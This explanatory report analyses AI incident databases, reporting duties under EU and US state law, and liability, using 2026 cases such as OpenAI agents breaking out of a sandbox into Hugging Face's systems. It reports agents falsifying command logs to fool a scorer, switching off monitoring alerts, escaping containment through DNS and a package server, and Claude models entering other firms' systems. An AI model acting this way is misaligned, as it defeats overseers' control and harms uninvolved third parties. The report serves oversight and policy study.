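Editors' choices also affect its trends. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new records from May to July 2026, 36% more than the 109 that an earlier roundup by Atherton reported for the previous three months. But many of the new records came from a deliberate search of Kosovo's local news, including for older events. Atherton, who edits the database, warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

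Automatic labels add errors that are hard to notice in a total. The OECD's record of the 2025 espionage campaign, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), includes an article about how Anthropic measures political bias in Claude. The AI Incident Database also uses language models for some of its classifications. According to the database, the developers of one such tool found that commentary in news reports contributed to mistakes, so the model that rates severity now receives only structured facts about the harm. The tool also stores a short reason for each decision, so a person can find out why a label is wrong.

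Dividing incident counts by the amount of AI news only partly solves the problem. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to attract more attention. But that share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits. Calculating a rate of harm requires a measure of use, such as the number of tasks agents carry out, and databases built from news don't have one.

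### Which classes go under-recorded

Jailbreaks are probably the most under-recorded of the five classes. A successful one may have no victim and leave no public trace, and the person who found it may report it privately for a bounty. Under the OECD's definition, a jailbreak is an incident only if someone uses the output to cause harm.

Incident databases also contain few product flaws that vendors fixed before anyone got hurt, which are easier to find in CVE records. Someone who compared the classes using only incident databases would conclude that AI software has few security bugs.

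Databases record corporate breaches inconsistently. When outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Mitos [sic] AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* (2026) treated the harm as only potential. But the OECD's monitor labelled Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems an AI incident because it had exposed customers' account data. Breaches that companies keep quiet don't appear at all, and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI was missing until the press found out about it.

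Platform misuse is the easiest class to find, although it is recorded under other names. Of Atherton's 148 records, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 25 concern influence operations, and 12 concern sexual abuse or intimate images. Most of these 64 would count as platform misuse. A separate group of 11, for agents and cybersecurity, includes both criminals' use of AI and other incidents such as prompt injection and the Hugging Face attack. Misuse is still under-recorded when victims of a hack can't tell that the attacker used AI.

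Model-initiated actions have received so much coverage since July 2026 that a single event can have several records. But the databases may still miss many of them, because the public usually learns of an incident during testing only if the developer looks for it and discloses it. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* classification page covers 988 incidents and lists only 22 as occurring before deployment. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI, unlike some older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. When someone else's model attacks a company, that company may be the only one able to notice, and two of the companies whose systems Claude entered did not notice the intrusion.

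## Who must be told, how fast, and who is liable

If someone else's AI model breaks into a company's systems, the company may find out only if the model's developer tells it. No single law requires the developer to do this. Several laws require different companies to notify different authorities, and most of these laws cover one kind of harm or product.

### The main duties as of December 2026

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
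|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" with a high-risk AI system: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The national market surveillance authority or, for some providers, the EU's AI Office |
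| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as weight theft, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability under active exploitation, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report | The national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
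| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case |
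| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident", as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the event, not when it happens. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore report an event months after it happened without missing a deadline.

Article 73 binds only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it covers less than its list of harms suggests. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that amendments called the Digital Omnibus have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The rules that determine which systems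 are high-risk are in the same chapter of the Act as those requirements, so Article 73 may have little practical effect until then.

The Code of Practice is more relevant to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Signing it is voluntary, but the duty it spells out, from Article 55 of the Act, also binds companies that don't sign.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and falls on manufacturers. It covers software that customers install, such as Claude Code, but generally not a service that runs entirely on the vendor's servers. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides how the data is used must notify the authority within 72 hours. Its suppliers must tell it about a breach "without undue delay", but they have no fixed deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and limiting the duty to notify the authority to high-risk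 breaches.

### How the five classes fit these duties

| Class | AI Act and Code | Cyber Resilience Act | GDPR | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with no victim | No | No | No | No |
| Platform misuse | If the model contributed to serious harm | The maker of any software whose flaw the attacker exploited | The victim, if it held personal data | Only if the harm is catastrophic |
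| Product flaw | Only after serious harm | Once attackers exploit it | The customer, if the flaw exposed personal data | Hardly ever |
| Corporate breach | Under the Code, for a serious breach such as weight theft | If it makes the product itself unsafe | If the intruder reached personal data | Weight theft, if it leads to death or injury |
| Model-initiated action | If serious harm results | Unclear | The organisation that the model entered | After death, injury or catastrophe, or for some kinds of deception |

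None of these laws covers a jailbreak until somebody uses the output. They would not have required Anthropic to report Amazon's finding, even though the dispute over Fable 5 ended in an export-control order.

Flaws that researchers find before criminals do also fall outside these reporting rules. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised system doesn't trigger Article 73 unless it causes harm, so the article would not cover a flaw like EchoLeak on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover such a flaw either if nobody has exploited it.

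It is unclear how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to model-initiated actions. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in JFrog's package server, but they did so on a machine that OpenAI itself ran, and no person meant them to. The flaws came to light before the Act's reporting duty began. If the same thing happened now, the manufacturer would have to decide whether a model can be a malicious actor. Reporting the flaws would be sensible either way, since criminals could find them too.

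The GDPR's definition of a breach covers accidental loss as well as theft, so an agent that deletes a live customer database can trigger the duty to notify. That duty falls on whoever holds the data, who may know the least about what happened. When Claude Opus 4.7 took several hundred rows of user data from a real company, that company would have been responsible for any GDPR notice, but Anthropic had the record of the intrusion.

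More than one duty can also apply to the same incident, and a vendor that meets only one may break the law. Suppose a vendor learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers have used a bug in its coding tool to copy customers' chats from its servers. It must send the cybersecurity authorities an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It probably must also send the data protection authority a separate notice by the same time on Thursday. If the attackers also copied the weights of a leading general-purpose model, the vendor has until Saturday under the Code to tell the AI Office.

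### Testing the Hugging Face intrusion against SB 53

California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) created the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds of event that count as a critical safety incident:

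| Kind of event | Does it require death or injury? | Hugging Face intrusion | Jailbreak with no victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them | Yes | Not met: no injury | Not met: the user gets only answers |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not met: no sign of harm on that scale | Not met: no harm |
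| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes | Not met: OpenAI lost control, but there was no injury | Not met |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No | Arguable | Not met: the user deceives the model, not the model its developer |

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the table assumes that at least one of the models involved qualifies. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. That doesn't exempt it, because the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

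Only the deception clause is open to serious argument. It also requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's AI law excludes tests only in its deception clause, and that exclusion covers tests meant to provoke deception. ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, was meant to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

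METR found that some of the agents had deceptively falsified the record of their commands. This may be enough if OpenAI's automated scorer counts as one of its "controls". But the agents were apparently trying to fool the scorer, not the people supervising them. And exploiting a flaw to get through a network barrier isn't obviously deception.

The condition about catastrophic risk is just as uncertain. The agents were trying to get records of a hacking test, which is far less serious than causing a billion dollars in damage. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both.

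Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered SB 53, the RAISE Act or a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

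Snow's answer is probably right for the intrusion itself. Even if the deception clause applied, OpenAI would have to report that its agents had faked some commands, and the break-in at another company would be background. A later case seems to fit better because it is much closer to subverting a developer's controls. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A lawyer would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

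The law would not have informed the public any sooner in July. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so a 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after the company's public announcement. KQED notes that a report to the state is not a report to the public. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but The National (2026) could not establish at the time whether the company had notified the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity.

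### Intent, knowledge and liability

A company's duty to report an incident is separate from the question of who is to blame for it. Hacking laws mostly require intent or knowledge. The main offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

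The extortionists and spies who used Claude had both. Using a model to type the commands doesn't make them less liable, any more than using a script would.

A model-initiated action may involve nobody with the state of mind that a crime requires. A court can't convict a model, because it is not a legal person, and the people who ran the test meant the model to attack only a practice machine. Carelessness isn't enough, because even the US offence of recklessly damaging a computer requires that the person entered it intentionally. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, it would probably be a crime under the US act and lead to an indictment or sanctions.

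Prosecutors would have a much better case if staff learned during an incident that their agents were inside someone else's server and let them continue. In June, OpenAI's responders saw its agents probe the company's own network and let the run continue. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening.

Jailbreakers usually break the vendor's terms of use rather than hacking law, because the vendor has allowed them to send prompts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use a system doesn't commit the offence of exceeding authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Researchers who break into an AI company uninvited are in a weaker position, because they intend to gain access without permission. Federal prosecutors have had a policy since 2022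 of not charging good-faith security research, but it gives researchers no legal right to avoid prosecution.

Civil law is better suited to model-initiated actions, because a negligence claim depends on whether a company took reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen, not on the model's state of mind. For product flaws, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim without proving that the maker was at fault. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

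Courts have little to guide them. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish without human direction.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code lets the state seek to end a public nuisance, which is a harm to rights that a whole community shares. The suit does not depend on anyone having intended the attack.

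The complaint makes four main allegations:

- OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.
- The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because the company tested those models in an environment with known weaknesses and missed or ignored signs that agents had got out.
- OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight.
- The company obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

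The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Bonta wants the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, repay money they improperly obtained, give up any profits from the practices, and each pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Counting 80 losses of control once each would make the two defendants owe $400,000 together, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but counting every customer who relied on a misleading promise could bring the total to billions. The orders to stop the practices may matter more than the penalty, because they could put a judge in charge of how OpenAI tests its models.

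OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

Other companies have had similar incidents, but that is a weak defence and, if anything, suggests that developers should have seen the risk coming. Those incidents have also led to a wider suit, in which four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other things, that AI agents entered an Australian government health database and sent a false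 report to Philadelphia's police.

The state's argument about foreseeability looks strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes evidence from OpenAI's own investigation that training had rewarded agents for using unintended methods. OpenAI also restarted its tests knowing that agents had taken over the package server, although it repaired the server first, which may count as reasonable care.

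The nuisance claim is harder to prove. The attack had few identified victims, so the claim depends on arguing that everyone with a computer on the internet is burdened by having to guard against another attack. OpenAI can reply that its new controls have already reduced the danger, though an agent got past some of them in September.

Bonta rejects the idea of passing "the blame to machines", Wells reported in the Wall Street Journal article *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026). Bonta repeated the main allegations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case was still at its opening stage in early December, and no court has tested the claims. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

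Other states are also investigating. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and the Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition that demanded information from the company.

### Whether companies should have to report near misses

California needed subpoenas to learn about the 80 incidents because almost none of the duties above cover an event that harmed nobody. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, according to Fortune (2026). LawAI argues that governments know far less about AI than the companies do, and that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events. It also argues that evidence from real incidents can settle disagreements about the risks.

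Events in the summer of 2026 support this argument. Anthropic checked its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, and eventually found four break-ins, one of them from January. If OpenAI had been required to report in May that its agents were reaching the internet through a package server, other developers might have started looking two months earlier.

KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that the silence of companies such as Google and Meta didn't mean they had none. Google and Meta later confirmed cases. One of the disclosures KQED mentions is a clear near miss, in which an unreleased OpenAI model got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, the code-sharing site. OpenAI chose to publish the incident, but another company could have kept quiet.

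One objection is that a duty to report every suspicious sign would overwhelm the regulator. Anthropic's search of its transcripts found millions with signs of internet access, but only four contained a serious incident. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that too much administrative work can itself cause failures. A narrower duty would help, such as one to report any case in which a model crosses a boundary meant to contain it, whether or not it reaches anyone. That would cover the GitHub post and an OpenAI model's escape through DNS in September, but not millions of routine web addresses.

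Another objection is that a useful report may reveal how a company trains its models. Fear of revealing secrets can lead to under-reporting, which Pustozerova and colleagues say has happened with the Biological Weapons Convention. They suggest European aviation rules as a better example. Those rules combine mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details, and protect people from punishment when they report honest mistakes.

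Removing names from incident reports would hide frontier AI developers less well than it hides airlines, because there are only a few developers. Readers would still recognize OpenAI in a report about 1,200 agents on a message board. Protection from punishment is also hard to combine with suits like California's, which uses OpenAI's own admission of 80 incidents against it. A company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer to count fewer incidents. One compromise would be to protect prompt reports of near misses, but not concealment or harm to outsiders.

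The most technical objection is that a report could expose weaknesses and tell criminals which flaw to try next. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe an attacker who knows what reports must contain and designs an attack that won't show up in them, and another who attacks a company just to force its secrets into a report. Publishing only totals doesn't fully solve this, because someone could file carefully designed reports and compare the totals to work out what a competitor had reported.

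These are reasons to restrict who reads a report, not to go without one. A regulator could receive the details at once and publish a general account after the problem is fixed, much as researchers wait for a repair before publishing product flaws. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public release, reproducing an incident and use in court.

### What an incident report should contain

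California's form need cover only four items: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is enough to alert an official but not to work out what went wrong. For security incidents involving agents, Pustozerova and colleagues want a much fuller record, based on the views of 23 experts:

| Part of the record | Fields |
|---|---|
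| The agent and the path it took | Messages between agent and user; the model's written reasoning; where outside data came from, and its version; everything the agent read and changed; the autonomy its design allowed; the autonomy it actually had at the time |
| What the agent could do | Trust boundaries; available tools and their versions; tools used, with inputs and responses; actions on the operating system; the identity the agent acted under; the chain of delegation back to the original person or agent; the login tokens it used |
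| Other agents and components | The planned arrangement of agents; the agents that actually took part; the protocols that coordinated them; all messages between them |

Several fields come in pairs, one for the design and one for what happened, because the difference between them often explains the incident. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, worked together through a message board. That was the most important fact about the attack, and a record of the design alone would have missed it.

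Tracing the chain of delegation helps to classify an incident. If the chain leads back to a customer who named the target, the case is platform misuse. If it leads to a hidden instruction in an email, the cause is prompt injection. If it ends at a test that named a different target, the model probably acted unprompted.

Investigators need the full record, but the report they send should contain less. A thief could use any working login tokens in it, so the report can list the account each token belonged to and leave out the token.

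Companies have to decide what to record before anything goes wrong, because much of an agent's context disappears when its run ends. The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That may be too short, because Anthropic's staff did not find the January break-in until August, and by then a company keeping logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence.
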